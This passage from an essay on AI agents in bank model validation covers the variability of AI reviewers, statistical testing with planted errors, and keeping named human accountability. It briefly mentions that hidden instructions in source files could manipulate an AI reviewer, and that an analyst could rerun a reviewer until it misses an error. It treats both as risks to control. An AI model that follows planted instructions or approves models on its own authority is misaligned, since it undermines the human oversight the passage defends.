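1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%.

Those reviews would cost $30,000. The true probability is lower because reviewers tend to miss the same errors, but the sample would still be cheap protection against a $10 million loss.

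A bank that relies on an AI reviewer has to keep validating it, because good performance in tests may not last. According to National Law Review, the OCC recognises that conventional validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary, that change often or that rely on another company's AI model. Steptoe likewise reports that validating such a system at a single point in time may be insufficient. *Recursive Governance* (2026) explains that an agent may take different steps when given the same instructions twice. The AI reviewer can vary in this way, although the finished workbook does not.

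Because an AI reviewer's findings vary between runs, an analyst can also rerun it until it misses an error. If the reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a particular error each time, and the runs are independent, an analyst who tries three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one report that omits it. The bank can prevent this by recording every run and requiring someone to resolve each reported problem. Hidden instructions in source files could also manipulate the reviewer, as they can the builder, and *The End of Code Review* treats them as a serious threat in software.

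To track the reviewer's performance, the bank can repeat a test with planted errors after every update. The test needs many cases, for the same reason that a bank needs many clean reviews before it can trust a low error rate. Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates that 12 independent cases without a miss still allow a miss rate of up to about 22% at 95% confidence, and that showing a rate below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss. Published detection rates are so far below 100% that a bank is unlikely to achieve this soon.

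Finally, the proposal assumes that a bank can do without a named person who answers for each model. Ahmadi Achachlouei rejects this, arguing that an agent must never have the authority to approve models or waive tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on AI applications in finance, says any AI judge should be controlled, auditable and subordinate to the purpose of the validation. The OCC's examples also give the proposal little support. National Law Review describes the framework's lowest-risk tier as tools that people fully control, so an AI system that approves models by itself would not belong there, however small the models.

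One compromise is for a person to sign off a whole class of models. A senior manager at the invented bank could approve a particular agent, its instructions, the automated tests and a limit on the total amount covered. The manager would then answer for every workbook produced under those conditions. The approval would expire when the total reached the limit, the vendor updated the agent or a human sample found too many errors. The manager would not see most of the workbooks, but would have a reason to make sure the tests and samples were good enough.
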